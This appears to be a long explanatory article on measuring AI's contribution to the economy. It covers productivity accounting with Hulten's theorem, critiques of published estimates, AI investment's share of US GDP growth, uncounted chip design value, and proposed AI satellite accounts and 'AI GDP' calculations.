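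Suppose instead that better software makes the returns more accurate and the adviser still charges $100. Real GDP rises only if the price index for tax advice accounts for the improvement. The same problem arises when a software company adds AI features to a product without raising its price. Brookings notes that current deflators are often too coarse or slow to capture such gains. It recommends that US agencies experiment with using benchmark scores, reliability data and user ratings to adjust software prices.

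## Measuring what AI adds for the businesses and people who use it

Customers buy AI because they expect it to be worth more to them than it costs. Their gain is what it turns out to be worth minus what it costs, which can be many times the price or less than zero. AI can therefore add more or less to the economy than customers spend on it. Measuring the gain means finding out what AI replaced, who kept the savings, and what people did with the time and money it freed.

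### Where a $20 saving goes

A firm sells a custom program for $100. It spends $90 on labor and keeps $10, which just covers the cost of its equipment and offices. With an AI coding tool it spends $25 on AI and $45 on labor, so the program costs $20 less to make. The firm can keep the $20 as profit or cut its price to $80. The table assumes that the AI provider buys no inputs and charges just enough to cover its costs.

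| | Before AI | With AI, price stays at $100 | With AI, price cut to $80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | $100 | $100 | $80 |
| AI services | $0 | $25 | $25 |
| Labor | $90 | $45 | $45 |
| Profit | $10 | $30 | $10 |
| Firm's value added | $100 | $75 | $55 |
| AI provider's value added | $0 | $25 | $25 |
| **Total, current dollars** | **$100** | **$100** | **$80** |
| **Total, at the old price** | **$100** | **$100** | **$100** |

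If the firm keeps the $20, total value added stays at $100 and the saving appears as profit, with nothing to link it to AI. If the firm cuts its price, value added in current dollars falls to $80. Real value added stays at $100 only if the price index records the cut. If the index misses it, measured real value added falls by 20 percent, although the customer received the same program.

The saving raises GDP once the freed labor and capital produce something else. The firm releases $45 of labor and the AI provider uses $25 of labor and capital, which leaves $20 of resources free. If they produce $20 of other goods, real GDP rises to $120 in both cases. If the released workers stay unemployed, GDP doesn't rise, and the gain to the firm or its customers comes at the workers' expense.

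The AI bill would be $25 even if the tool worked much better or worse. The firm would lose $5 by using AI if labor costs fell only to $70, and gain $55 if they fell to $10. The value of the labor replaced is $45, the $20 saving plus the $25 bill, but this overstates AI's contribution because providing the AI used $25 of resources.

### Hulten's theorem

In 1978 the economist Charles Hulten showed how to add up such savings across an economy. As Baqaee and Farhi (2019), in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks*, state the theorem, it gives the growth in economy-wide total factor productivity (TFP), the output an economy gets from a given amount of labor and capital:

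economy-wide productivity growth = sum over producers of (sales ÷ GDP) × producer's productivity growth

The theorem uses Domar weights, which are based on sales, because a firm that becomes 1 percent more productive saves about 1 percent of all its inputs, including those it buys from other firms.

In the five-firm chain behind the tax return, sales total $196 and GDP is $100. If every firm becomes 1 percent more productive, the adviser saves $1.00, the agent company $0.45, the model lab $0.30, the cloud firm $0.18 and the power company $0.03. These savings total $1.96, so the same labor and capital can produce 1.96 percent more. Each firm passes its saving to the next, so the price of a tax return falls by about 1.96 percent.

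A 1 percent productivity gain at only the chain's three AI firms raises output by 0.93 percent, although they produce just 37 percent of GDP. Gross sales are therefore the right weights for productivity gains, but they overstate an industry's size.

The weights and the productivity figures have to describe the same set of firms. If the agent company and the lab merge, their combined sales are $40 and their savings are still $0.75, or 1.875 percent of sales. Multiplying this percentage by the merged company's weight of 0.40 gives the same 0.75 percent gain for the economy. Applying that weight to the separate firms' 1 percent gains would give 0.40 percent, which is too low.

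Extra calls in an agent pipeline raise a lab's Domar weight without raising productivity. When the pipeline in the chain made a third more calls for the same return, the lab's sales rose from $30 to $40. Under the theorem, the extra $10 counts as a loss at the agent company, which used more inputs to deliver the same software.

BEA and the Bureau of Labor Statistics use Domar weights in their joint accounts of industry productivity. The computer and electronics industry accounted for about 1.5 percent of value added but more than a quarter of US productivity growth between 1997 and 2024 (BEA 2026, *Integrated BEA-BLS Industry-Level Production Account, 1997–2024*). An industry's share of GDP can therefore be a poor guide to how much it contributes to growth.

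### Where the theorem fails

Hulten's theorem assumes competitive markets, in which prices match the cost of making one more unit. When firms charge more than that, sales understate how strongly a supplier's gain affects prices further along the chain. *Allocative Efficiency and the Returns to Innovation* (2026) therefore distinguishes cost-based from revenue-based Domar weights. Suppose $20 of the tax adviser's $100 price is profit above cost. The $40 the adviser spends on agent software is 40 percent of its sales but half of its costs, so the agent company's weight is about 0.56 when based on costs, up from 0.45 when based on revenue. Resources moving between firms can add to this effect or offset it.

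Debt can also make a sector's sales a poor guide to its importance. *Rigidity and default in production networks* (2026) proves, for one class of economies, that the theorem fails if any sector faces a positive cost of debt. Even a sector with a small Domar weight can then have a large effect on welfare.

Hulten's theorem is also only an approximation for small changes. Baqaee and Farhi compare Walmart with electricity production, each with sales of roughly 4 percent of US GDP. The theorem gives them equal weight, but losing much of the electricity supply would do far more damage because other producers can't easily replace it.

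Large improvements cause the same problem in reverse. Suppose drafting accounts for 40 percent of the cost of a tax return and the adviser's own work for 60 percent, and every return needs both in fixed proportions. If AI makes drafting ten times as productive, the cost per return falls from $100 to $64, so the same resources produce 56 percent more returns. Applying the original weight of 0.40 to the whole change would predict 151 percent more. Even free drafting would raise output only 67 percent, because each return would still need $60 of the adviser's work. For a 10 percent improvement in drafting, the predicted increase of 3.9 percent is close to the true 3.8 percent.

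Averaging the Domar weight before and after a large change gives a better approximation. Drafting's share of the cost falls from 40 percent to about 6 percent, so using the average weight gives a predicted gain of 70 percent, much closer to 56 percent. Baqaee and Farhi corrected for the change in oil's weight, which raised the estimated damage of the 1970s oil shocks from 0.23 to 0.61 percent of world output. They also calculate that the growing weight of slow-improving sectors reduced US productivity growth between 1948 and 2014 by 20 percentage points.

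Substitution can instead make the gain larger than the theorem predicts, because customers can switch from rivals to a lab that becomes much more productive. Baqaee and Farhi note that firms within a sector tend to be substitutes, while whole sectors tend to depend on one another. Forecasts for the whole economy therefore have to account for more bottlenecks than a single company's results would show.

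### Acemoglu's estimate and its critics

*The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2025), the best-known application of the theorem to AI, estimates a productivity gain of at most 0.66 percent over ten years. The calculation multiplies the share of the economy's tasks that AI affects by the average cost saving on each. About 19.9 percent of tasks are exposed to AI, and Acemoglu expects companies to find automation worthwhile for 23 percent of those, or 4.6 percent of all tasks. Early experiments suggested that AI saves about 27 percent of labor costs, which comes to 14.4 percent of total costs. Multiplying 4.6 percent by 14.4 percent gives 0.66 percent.

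In a $30 trillion economy, 0.66 percent is about $200 billion a year, slightly less than the $219 billion estimated earlier for US spending on AI computing in 2025. The $200 billion is a saving after costs, while the $219 billion is the cost of one input, so the similar figures don't show that AI only breaks even.

*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) gets a far larger figure from a similar calculation. Its experiment on consulting, data analysis and management tasks found that each year of progress in leading models cut completion time by 8 percent. To project this forward, it multiplies the share of tasks exposed (19.9 percent) by an average productivity boost (175.1 percent) and a labor share (57 percent), which gives about 20 percent over ten years.

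That result is too high for two reasons. First, it treats a 175 percent boost in output per hour as a 175 percent saving in labor time. A worker who produces 2.75 times as much per hour spends 64 percent less time on each task, which gives a gain of about 7 percent. Second, the calculation assumes that companies will automate every exposed task. Using Acemoglu's 23 percent instead lowers the gain to 1.7 percent, which is still two and a half times his own figure.

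The 23 percent is probably the most outdated of Acemoglu's inputs, because AI prices have since fallen and models can do longer jobs. The Federal Reserve (2026) observed in July that the length of the software tasks models can complete with a 50 percent success rate had been doubling every several months. If companies automated all the exposed tasks at the saving Acemoglu originally assumed, the gain would be 2.9 percent. But Acemoglu argues that even 0.66 percent could be too high, because the early evidence came from tasks that AI learns easily.

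*Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a forum critique, points out that Acemoglu's paper lists four ways AI could raise productivity, but the paper's 0.66 percent estimate covers only two of them, automating tasks and giving workers tools that help with their remaining tasks. The estimate therefore leaves out gains from new kinds of work, which Hulten's theorem cannot capture because a product that doesn't yet exist has no sales.

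### Evidence from tasks and workplaces

Rinehart (2026), in *The Evidence on Generative AI and the American Economy*, told a Senate committee that randomized trials, natural experiments and surveys now cover customer support, programming, legal analysis, writing and education. Trials can isolate AI's effect on a task, but a company's gain also depends on how much of the job that task makes up and how workers use the time they save. If AI saves 30 percent of the time on a task that takes up a fifth of the working week, the worker saves 6 percent of the week. If the worker uses only half of that time productively, the company gains 3 percent of the week, before accounting for the cost of the AI.

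*Joules-to-GDP* (Zeinali, Saad-Falcon and colleagues, 2026) estimated the value of AI's work in 44 occupations using a benchmark of 220 professional tasks. If a judging model rated the AI's work at least as good as an expert's, the paper valued it at the expert's time multiplied by the occupation's median wage, and otherwise at zero. The best of five models, GLM 5.2, produced an estimated $74.19 of value per task at a cost of $1.92.

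Zeinali and colleagues found that the net gain of $72.27 a task falls 70 percent, to about $22, when the comparison is with an expert who also uses AI. The gain shrinks because these experts worked faster and the model matched them only half as often. The estimate also leaves out the time a company would spend checking which results are good enough to use. At $43 an hour, half an hour of checking per task would cancel the remaining gain.

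Companies' own reports suggest smaller effects. A survey of American executives by Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Productivity, and Work*, found that AI adoption was widespread but shallow. Executives reported productivity gains, but the gains the researchers could measure were smaller. The gains came mainly from innovation and demand, not cost cutting. Studies that count only hours saved may therefore miss part of the benefit, such as a better product that brings in new customers.

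### What industry statistics show

In *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts*, Highfill and Samuels (2026) compare AI-intensive industries with the rest. They classify an industry as AI-intensive if its sector was in the top quarter for the share of companies using AI in 2022. They measure how much each group's growth changed in 2022 and 2023 from its 1998–2021 average, and take the difference between the two changes. By this measure, productivity growth was about 2.1 percentage points a year higher in AI-intensive industries, which also saved on labor and purchased inputs.

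A companion paper, Highfill and Samuels (2026), in *Early Evidence on the Relationship Between AI, Costs, and Prices*, uses the same method for prices. It finds that prices grew about 2.3 points a year more slowly in AI-intensive industries, as in the example where the software firm cut its price. The averages behind both results show where the differences came from:

| Average annual growth | AI-intensive, to 2021 | AI-intensive, 2022–23 | Other industries, to 2021 | Other industries, 2022–23 | Estimated effect |
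|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total factor productivity | 0.7% | 2.0% | 0.5% | −0.4% | +2.1 points |
| Labor productivity | 2.9% | 3.0% | 1.2% | 0.0% | +1.3 points |
| Output prices | 1.2% | 2.3% | 2.2% | 5.6% | −2.3 points |

Price growth sped up in AI-intensive industries, and the estimated effect is negative only because it sped up much more in other industries during the inflation of 2022 and 2023. Similarly, almost all of the labor productivity effect and about two-fifths of the total factor productivity effect come from a slowdown in the other industries. The method assumes that broad economic changes affect both groups equally, which is doubtful for years that included the recovery from the pandemic.

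The size of the productivity effect is also hard to believe. Only 5.2 percent of companies used AI in 2022, and the best-known chatbots arrived at the end of that year. Even if AI users produced a fifth of an industry's output, their productivity would have had to grow about 11 percentage points a year faster to raise the industry's productivity growth by 2.1 points. When Highfill and Samuels instead classified industries by AI use in 2018, the productivity effect was no longer statistically significant, but the labor savings and slower price growth remained.

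Measured productivity can also include the contribution of AI that the accounts miss. If the software firm's AI tool came at no extra charge with a subscription it already had, its recorded inputs would fall from $100 to $55 instead of to $80. Its productivity would then appear to rise 82 percent instead of 25 percent. BEA therefore suggests that fast productivity growth in AI-intensive industries may show where measures of AI use are missing.

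BEA's April update extends the data to 2024. Productivity grew faster than the national average in nine of the 11 AI-intensive industries between 2021 and 2024. But one of the 11 is real estate, where BEA warns that its treatment of owner-occupied housing may distort the figures. BEA does not claim that AI caused any of the gains.

*AI Expectations and Outcomes*, a July study by Highfill and Samuels, looks for AI's effects by comparing the reasons early adopters gave for using it in a 2019 survey with later changes in their industries. They found some links, including heavier use of research and development, but call the relationship between motives and outcomes murky. If companies are still reorganizing around AI, its costs could appear in the data before the gains.

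### What national productivity shows

The faster growth in AI-intensive industries hasn't shown up in BEA's national total. Total factor productivity grew 0.60 percent a year from 2021 to 2024, slightly less than the 0.66 percent a year over the previous 24 years. GDP growth was faster mainly because labor contributed more.

In *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?*, Çakır Melek and Miller (2026) report that U.S. labor productivity, or output per hour, has risen well above its pre-pandemic trend since late 2022. A small set of industries accounts for most of the gains. Industries with higher AI adoption grew faster, but adoption explains little of the change in national productivity.

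As of March 2026, the economist Alex Imas, in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, sees signs of AI gains in a large upward revision to the national data. But Federal Reserve economists Carollo and colleagues judge that AI's effect on national productivity is small so far, because the recent pickup mostly reflects changes that began before generative AI spread. This timing argument is stronger than one based on the size of the revision, although it doesn't rule out a growing contribution from AI since then.

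Company statements don't settle the disagreement. The St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* (2026) examined about 490,000 earnings calls by 5,198 public companies between 2000 and 2025 to see how executives discuss productivity and AI. Earnings calls are frequent and easy to compare, but they record what managers say and expect, and managers have reasons to present AI spending favorably to investors.

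### What free AI is worth to its users

Free chatbots add nothing to household consumption in the national accounts, so any estimate of what users gain from them must come from other sources. BEA's *Digital Economy* lists the agency's earlier experiments in valuing free media and online content, but its papers on AI cover production, costs and business use. There is no official estimate of what free AI is worth to consumers.

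ChatGPT's free accounts would cost $92 billion a year at the subscription price, but their value to users could be higher or lower. Users' choice not to subscribe shows only that the paid version's extra features are worth less than $20 a month to them.

A better method is to offer people money to give up the service for a month and see how much they require. Researchers need to follow through on some of the offers, because people answer more carefully when real money is at stake. If 385 million users required an average of $5 a month, free access would be worth about $23 billion a year. At $30 a month, it would be worth about $139 billion.

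The result depends on what people are asked to give up. Someone might accept $5 to stop using one chatbot for a month, because another is just as good, but ask for $30 to go without all of them. Adding up separate estimates for two chatbots would give $10, a third of what free AI is worth to that person. For paying customers, the researcher must also subtract the subscription fee, since consumption already includes it.

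Analysts can report estimates of these gains alongside GDP as a measure of welfare, but the gains don't count toward GDP. A person who values a free chatbot at $30 a month hasn't received $30 of income or bought $30 of goods, so adding the estimates to AI companies' value added would mix two different quantities.

### Does much of AI's output leave no trace?

The research firm SemiAnalysis argues in *AI Dark Output* that official statistics will miss much of AI's output. It calls this "dark output" and includes both work that AI takes over from people and new work that nobody would have paid for at the old price. In one example, a company that used to buy a $10,000 human-resources service now does the same work itself with $10 of tokens, and SemiAnalysis says that GDP falls by $9,990.

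That is wrong for a purchase by a business, because the service was an input. Suppose the company has $100,000 of sales and no other inputs:

| | Buys the service | Uses AI |
|---|---|---|
| Company's value added | $90,000 | $99,990 |
| Service provider's value added | $10,000 | $0 |
| AI provider's value added | $0 | $10 |
| **Total** | **$100,000** | **$100,000** |

The $9,990 saving becomes the company's profit, just as the software firm's $20 did. If the company cuts its prices instead, real GDP stays the same as long as the price index records the cut. The gain therefore appears in the statistics, but not as a contribution from AI.

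The argument is much stronger for households. SemiAnalysis uses the example of a basic will, whose price fell from $400 to $150 over 30 years and could now fall to $0.50. If a family spends $0.50 on tokens instead of $150 on a lawyer, household consumption falls by $149.50. A price index that follows lawyers' fees misses the saving because it treats a will written with a chatbot as a different product. Real GDP therefore falls too, unless the family's savings and the lawyer's time go to something else.

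New work is harder to value. SemiAnalysis describes the price of a literature review falling from $2,000 to $2, so that people order one before every project. If a company that used to buy one review now buys 100, each of the 99 extra reviews is worth between $2 and $2,000 to it, because it buys them at the new price but didn't at the old one. Together they are worth between $198 and $198,000. If the reviews help the company win business, the accounts include that benefit in its sales.

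SemiAnalysis's headline figure of $1.5 trillion is the cost of the labor now doing tasks that current AI could credibly take over. SemiAnalysis makes clear that this is not an estimate of missing output, and most of the evidence it has collected shows AI helping workers instead of replacing them. Even if AI replaced all of that labor, the gain would be smaller because AI also costs money. At the software firm's ratio of $25 of AI for every $45 of labor, the gain would be about $670 billion.

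SemiAnalysis has weaker evidence that dark output already exists. It notes that 37 percent of tokens in Anthropic's usage data go to computing and mathematics, while investment in software has stayed on its old trend. Hidden output could explain this, since national accountants value the software firms write for themselves by what it costs to produce, and AI lowers that cost. But the same pattern would appear if many tokens produced little of use, or if AI replaced work that companies already did.

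Lichtenberg (2026), in *Fed study*, reports that one of the St. Louis Fed authors also raised the possibility that AI's gains are structurally invisible. But large gains from business use should eventually show up as higher profits or lower prices, so the small national effects so far are evidence against a large hidden gain there. They are much weaker evidence about gains to households, whose unpaid work GDP has never counted.

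Hidden output lowers measured growth only if it grows faster than the rest of the economy. Measured growth would be correct if hidden output stayed at 5 percent of GDP every year, but about two percentage points too low in a year when hidden output rose from 1 to 3 percent of GDP. In the precedent SemiAnalysis cites, the United States began counting research as investment in 2013, which added trillions of dollars to GDP for the 1990s but raised the growth rate only slightly.

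## Estimating AI's share of a country's GDP

Experiments and surveys can show what AI is worth to its users, but not how much of a country's GDP comes from AI. Analysts have three main ways to estimate that. They can work out how much AI investment adds to GDP growth, or build a satellite account, which gathers AI production from across the standard industries. They can also treat AI as a separate economy and calculate its GDP. The three methods measure different things:

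| Method | What it measures | Recent US figure |
|---|---|---|
| Investment's contribution to growth | How much of GDP growth comes from building AI capacity | 0.73 of 2.1 percentage points, first quarter of 2026 |
| Satellite account | AI producers' value added as a share of GDP | None yet |
| "AI GDP" | What AI computing produces, with human labor treated as an import | $250.7 billion in 2025, about 0.8 percent of GDP |

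### What AI investment adds to growth

A spending category's contribution to GDP growth is roughly its share of GDP multiplied by its growth rate. Suppose servers make up 1.5 percent of GDP and real spending on them rises 10 percent in a quarter. US growth figures are annual rates, so the contribution is 1.5 × 0.10 × 4 = 0.6 percentage points. If GDP grew 2.1 percent, servers accounted for 29 percent of that growth. AI's share of growth can therefore be many times its share of GDP.

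In *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, Federal Reserve economists Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026) use a formula of this kind, with a small correction for compounding. They add up the contributions of software, data centers, power facilities, and computers and related equipment. They then subtract net imports of computers and parts, because an imported server adds as much to imports as to investment and so leaves GDP unchanged.

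Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026) reports the Fed economists' results for two quarters. BEA (2026) put GDP growth at 0.5 percent for the fourth quarter of 2025.

| Percentage points of annualized growth | Fourth quarter of 2025 | First quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GDP growth | 0.5 | 2.1 |
| AI investment, before imports | 0.75 | 1.18 |
| Net imports of computers and parts | −0.61 | −0.45 |
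| AI investment, net of imports | 0.14 | 0.73 |
| Share of growth, before imports | 150% | 56% |
| Share of growth, net of imports | 28% | 35% |

AI's share of growth can exceed 100 percent when other parts of GDP, including imports, reduce growth. Shares become unstable when growth is close to zero, so it's safer to quote AI's contribution in percentage points. Shares also change when BEA revises GDP. Econbrowser's *AI Capex and Accounting for US GDP Growth* puts AI's first-quarter contribution at 0.63 of 1.6 points, apparently from an earlier GDP estimate. In the later figures, AI's contribution rose but its share fell from 39 to 35 percent.

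The 0.73-point estimate is probably too high, for three reasons. First, it subtracts only part of computer imports. BEA's trade figures don't separate computers for businesses from computers for households, so Soto and colleagues multiply computer imports by capital goods' share of all capital and consumer goods imports. If that share were 60 percent, they would have subtracted 0.45 points instead of the full 0.75, and subtracting the full amount would lower the net contribution from 0.73 to 0.43. Servers are capital goods and account for much of the recent rise in computer imports, so the scaling probably reduces the imports too much.

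Second, computer hardware makes up only about half of AI-related imports, according to research by Michael Waugh of the Minneapolis Fed that Axios cites. The rest includes electrical and cooling equipment. The Fed economists don't subtract imports of this equipment, although their figures for data centers and power facilities probably include some of it. Third, their investment categories include spending unrelated to AI, such as office computers and power lines to factories.

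### The third quarter of 2026

BEA's latest release, *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026), shows real GDP growing at an annual rate of 4.3 percent, up from 2.2 percent in the second quarter. GDP in current dollars grew 6.2 percent. BEA's first estimate of real growth was 3.4 percent. Wiseman (2026), in *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter*, reported that in the first estimate, investment in information processing equipment grew at a 37.4 percent rate and investment in software at 9.6 percent.

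AI investment may have added almost nothing to GDP once AI imports are subtracted. The economist Menzie Chinn, in Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026), finds that the positive contribution of AI investment and the negative contribution of AI imports were about equal in size.

Chinn's result doesn't contradict the Fed economists' 0.73 for the first quarter. Chinn counts investment in computers and software but leaves out data center buildings and power stations, which are mostly domestic construction. Chinn also includes semiconductors in imports and doesn't scale any imports down. These choices lower the net figure.

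Stockpiling could also make Chinn's figure too low. Analysts at the firm Euler told the Russian newspaper Kommersant (2026) that the rise in equipment imports was linked to tariffs due on December 4. Chinn's accounting subtracts imported equipment from AI's contribution, but if the equipment is still in a warehouse, it counts as inventory, which falls in the rest of GDP. James Hamilton notes in Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026) that inventories made the biggest difference from the previous quarter.

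GDP subtracts imports only to remove foreign production that investment or inventories already include. Euler's analysts estimated that AI equipment imports took about 1.5 points off third-quarter growth, and Kommersant misread this as evidence that AI spending is slowing the American economy.

### Why the quoted shares differ so much

Many published estimates are larger. Carpinelli and colleagues quote the Harvard economist Jason Furman's calculation that information processing equipment and software accounted for 92 percent of the increase in US demand in the first half of 2025. James Knightley of the bank ING put technology investment at 50.2 percent of growth over the year to the second quarter of 2026, without subtracting imports, and describes this as the broadest of several measures. PYMNTS's *AI Now Responsible for a Third of US Economic Growth* (2026) is less certain in its text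 than in its headline, reporting that AI-related developments "could be driving" around a third of growth.

Carpinelli and colleagues calculated technology investment's contribution to GDP growth in 2025 before and after subtracting imports. In the first quarter, it was more than one percentage point before the subtraction and almost 0.3 points after. The net contributions in the next two quarters were 0.6 and 0.2 points. The researchers estimate that the net contribution averaged around 20 percent of growth over the three quarters, though their rounded quarterly figures give about 15 percent. Technology investment makes up only about 4 percent of GDP.

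| Figure | What it covers | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| 92% (Furman), 50% (Knightley) | Technology investment, including imported equipment | How much of the growth in spending came from technology? |
| 35% (Soto and colleagues), 15–20% (Carpinelli and colleagues), about 0% (Chinn) | Technology investment minus imported equipment | How much of the growth in US production came from building AI capacity? |
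| About 40% (Carpinelli and colleagues) | Value added of technology industries, first half of 2025 | How much of the growth in US production came from these industries? |

On the production side of the accounts, computer manufacturing, data processing and computer services together added 0.5 percentage points to growth in the first quarter of 2025 and 0.7 in the second. Unlike the investment figures, these include services that existing data centers sold, but they also include much work unrelated to AI.

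None of these figures estimates how fast the economy would have grown without AI. Carpenters who build data centers might otherwise have built something else. Baker argues in *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report* (2026) that AI is drawing workers and chips away from other investment, and notes that spending on structures other than data centers has been falling since the start of 2025. He also attributes much of the growth in consumption to rising share prices, which he links to AI. The figures overstate AI's effect on growth to the extent that it crowds out other investment, and understate it to the extent that it leads shareholders to spend more.

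### The value missing from imported chips

US GDP also misses some American production that goes into imported servers. Epoch AI's *The Nvidia-sized hole in US GDP statistics* (2026) gives a simplified example of how this happens. Nvidia designs a chip and pays foreign contractors $10,000 to make it. It sells the chip for $40,000 to a foreign server maker, which sells it on to an American data center for $50,000.

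| | What GDP should record | What GDP does record |
|---|---|---|
| Investment by the data center's owner | +$50,000 | +$50,000 |
| Export of Nvidia's contribution | +$30,000 | $0 |
| Import of the finished chip | −$50,000 | −$50,000 |
| **Effect on GDP** | **+$30,000** | **$0** |

BEA's goods trade figures start from customs records, which don't include the Nvidia chip because it was made abroad and never shipped from the United States. Nobody pays Nvidia separately for the design, so there is no export of intellectual property. Apple's work on an iPhone mostly does count toward US GDP, because Apple adds its markup after the phone enters the country.

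Epoch AI uses Nvidia's US operating income as a proxy for the missing amount and estimates that reported GDP growth has been about 0.3 points too low in recent quarters. Adding that to the Fed economists' first-quarter result raises AI's share of growth from 35 percent to 43 percent (1.03 of 2.4 points). The correction is rough because the data that would replace the proxy don't exist.

Goldman Sachs had also estimated earlier that AI added more to "true" GDP than to the official figure, $160 billion versus $45 billion since 2022, according to Fortune (2025).

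Nvidia's profits appear in gross domestic income (GDI), the official measure of the economy based on income, but GDI has its own errors and was 0.9 percent below GDP in early 2026. International rules updated in 2025 call for counting sales like Nvidia's as US exports. The last time the rules changed, BEA took five years to adopt them.

In May 2026, BEA expanded its global value chain statistics to show the domestic and foreign content of each major component of GDP. Analysts could use these instead of the Fed economists' scaling, but Epoch AI points out that such statistics use the same trade data and so also miss Nvidia's contribution.

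### A satellite account for AI

A satellite account would give AI's share of GDP itself. BEA has found in this way that the marine economy made up 1.8 percent of GDP in 2022 and the digital economy 10.0 percent. The account regroups production that GDP already includes, so it doesn't change the total. Highfill and colleagues describe three steps:

1. Identify the relevant product categories in the supply and use tables, which record what each industry makes and who buys it.
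2. Estimate how much of each category belongs in the account.
3. Use the tables to calculate output, value added, employment and pay by industry.

The invented figures below show the calculation for AI. The last column applies each category's ratio of value added to output.

| Product category | Output | AI share | AI output | Value added per dollar | AI value added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | $100 billion | 50% | $50 billion | 0.6 | $30 billion |
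| Software publishing | $600 billion | 5% | $30 billion | 0.7 | $21 billion |
| Computer and data services | $500 billion | 20% | $100 billion | 0.6 | $60 billion |
| Research and development | $400 billion | 10% | $40 billion | 0.6 | $24 billion |
| **Total** | | | **$220 billion** | | **$135 billion** |

AI value added of $135 billion is 0.44 percent of GDP in a $31 trillion economy. Dividing AI's $220 billion of output by GDP would give 0.71 percent, but it would repeat the double counting. The estimate depends most on AI's share of each industry. If AI makes up 30 percent of computer and data services instead of 20, its value added rises to $165 billion, or 0.53 percent of GDP. The value-added ratios can also mislead, as the software industry's ratio did in the five-firm example.

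Step 1 is already difficult because agencies define AI differently. The Census Bureau's definition covers computer systems and software, while the US patent office lists eight component technologies, including AI hardware. Highfill and colleagues think data center construction could reasonably be included or excluded. BEA's director, Arora, seems to favor a broad account, since Arora lists data center construction, algorithm development and energy use among the activities BEA is measuring.

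Step 2 lacks data in every category:

| Category | Obstacle | Possible substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Trade statistics mix AI chips with other chips | Chipmakers' annual reports, or market data that BEA would have to buy |
| Software and data services | No category covers AI alone | Company accounts, or pay data for occupations such as data scientist |
| Research and development | Surveys have not asked about AI consistently since 2019 | New survey questions and federal budget documents |
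| Prices | No agency collects prices specifically for AI products | Private price data |

Highfill and colleagues expect new or changed government surveys to take many years, so the experimental statistics that Arora promised in June will probably rely on private data and company reports. In late November, BEA still listed them as planned for 2026. It now calls them statistics on the size of the American "SI economy," because a September executive order replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" across the executive branch. Finding the release may require searching for both terms.

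Publication delays would matter more for AI than for most subjects. BEA published its 2022 digital economy figures in December 2023. If AI value added grew as fast as US spending on AI computing did in 2025, a year-old figure would be about 40 percent of the current amount.

### AI GDP, line by line

Korinek and McKelvey estimate AI's GDP without waiting for official categories. They imagine that all data centers and AI labs sit on an island, which imports electricity and human labor from the mainland and sells AI services back. The island's GDP is what it produces minus what it imports. Training a model counts as investment, as it does in the standard accounts. Buying chips and buildings from the mainland doesn't change the island's GDP, because each purchase counts as both an investment and an import.

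The calculation starts from their estimate of $219.2 billion of US computing in 2025, which rests on electricity use and chip rental prices. The other lines follow from it:

| Line | 2025 | How they estimate it |
|---|---|---|
| Computing for training and research | +$109.6 billion | Half of all computing |
| AI services | +$164.4 billion | The other half, multiplied by 1.5 |
| Data center staff | −$0.4 billion | A fixed number of staff for a given amount of rack space |
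| Electricity | −$11.9 billion | Power use at industrial prices |
| AI services staff | −$11.0 billion | 10 percent of the computing that serves customers |
| **AI GDP** | **$250.7 billion** | |

The 1.5-fold markup represents the return on the models themselves and on the software that delivers them to customers.

Subtracting staff pay is the main departure from the standard rules, which count pay as part of value added. Adding back the $11.3 billion of pay gives about $262 billion. Korinek and McKelvey compare their total with the revenue of US passenger airlines, but this overstates the airlines' relative size, because revenue includes the cost of fuel and other inputs.

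### Testing the assumptions

Korinek and McKelvey call these rough calculations, and a short formula shows which assumptions matter. Let C be total computing in billions of dollars, t the share that goes to training and research, and m the markup:

AI GDP = C × [t + (m − 0.1)(1 − t)] − 12.3

The 0.1 is the pay of AI services staff, and the 12.3 is electricity and data center staff. With C = 219.2, t = 0.5 and m = 1.5, the formula returns the published figure. The table changes one assumption at a time:

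| Assumption | AI GDP in 2025 | Share of a $31 trillion GDP |
|---|---|---|
| As published | $251 billion | 0.8% |
| 30% of computing goes to training | $268 billion | 0.9% |
| 70% of computing goes to training | $233 billion | 0.8% |
| No markup on services | $196 billion | 0.6% |
| Services sell for twice the cost of computing | $306 billion | 1.0% |
| Rental prices 25% lower | $185 billion | 0.6% |
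| Rental prices 50% higher | $382 billion | 1.2% |

The least certain assumption is how computing is split between training models and serving customers, which Korinek and McKelvey base on anecdotal evidence, but it barely affects the total. A dollar of computing adds $1.00 if it trains a model and $1.40 if it serves customers. The split matters far more in the earlier single-company estimates, because the rent a lab pays for computing counts toward its contribution only if the computing builds an asset.

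The estimate changes almost in proportion to the rental prices used, and those prices vary widely. Carpinelli and colleagues report that major cloud companies quoted between $6.6 million and $10.1 million a year for the same type of server rack. Korinek and McKelvey use the lowest contract price for each chip because large buyers sign long-term contracts, and they hold that price constant over time. Using the lowest price could make the 2025 total too low, and holding it constant would distort growth if rents changed.

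A more serious problem is that much of the $164.4 billion isn't anyone's revenue. Bontadini and colleagues' estimates for 2025 total only $39 billion worldwide for API access and AI applications. Even if American data centers had earned all $39 billion, using that figure instead of $164.4 billion would cut AI GDP from $250.7 billion to about $125 billion. The difference includes free chatbots and companies' use of AI in their own products, which Korinek and McKelvey value at what the computing would cost to rent. They see the inclusion of free use as an advantage, but for an analyst who wants AI's share of official GDP, it is a reason not to simply divide $250.7 billion by GDP.

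As a cross-check, Korinek and McKelvey also estimated computing from worldwide chip sales. Spending grew 166 percent in 2025 by this method and 142 percent by the power method, which covers only the United States. They consider the two methods consistent given the difference in coverage.

### Real growth of 2,600 percent

In current dollars, AI GDP grew about 145 percent a year in 2024 and 2025. In real terms, Korinek and McKelvey put its growth at 2,600 percent in 2024 and 2,658 percent in 2025, mostly because they adjust for the 94 percent annual fall in the price of AI answers discussed earlier. Real AI GDP grew even faster than their measure of AI production because the island's imports of power and labor grew slowly.

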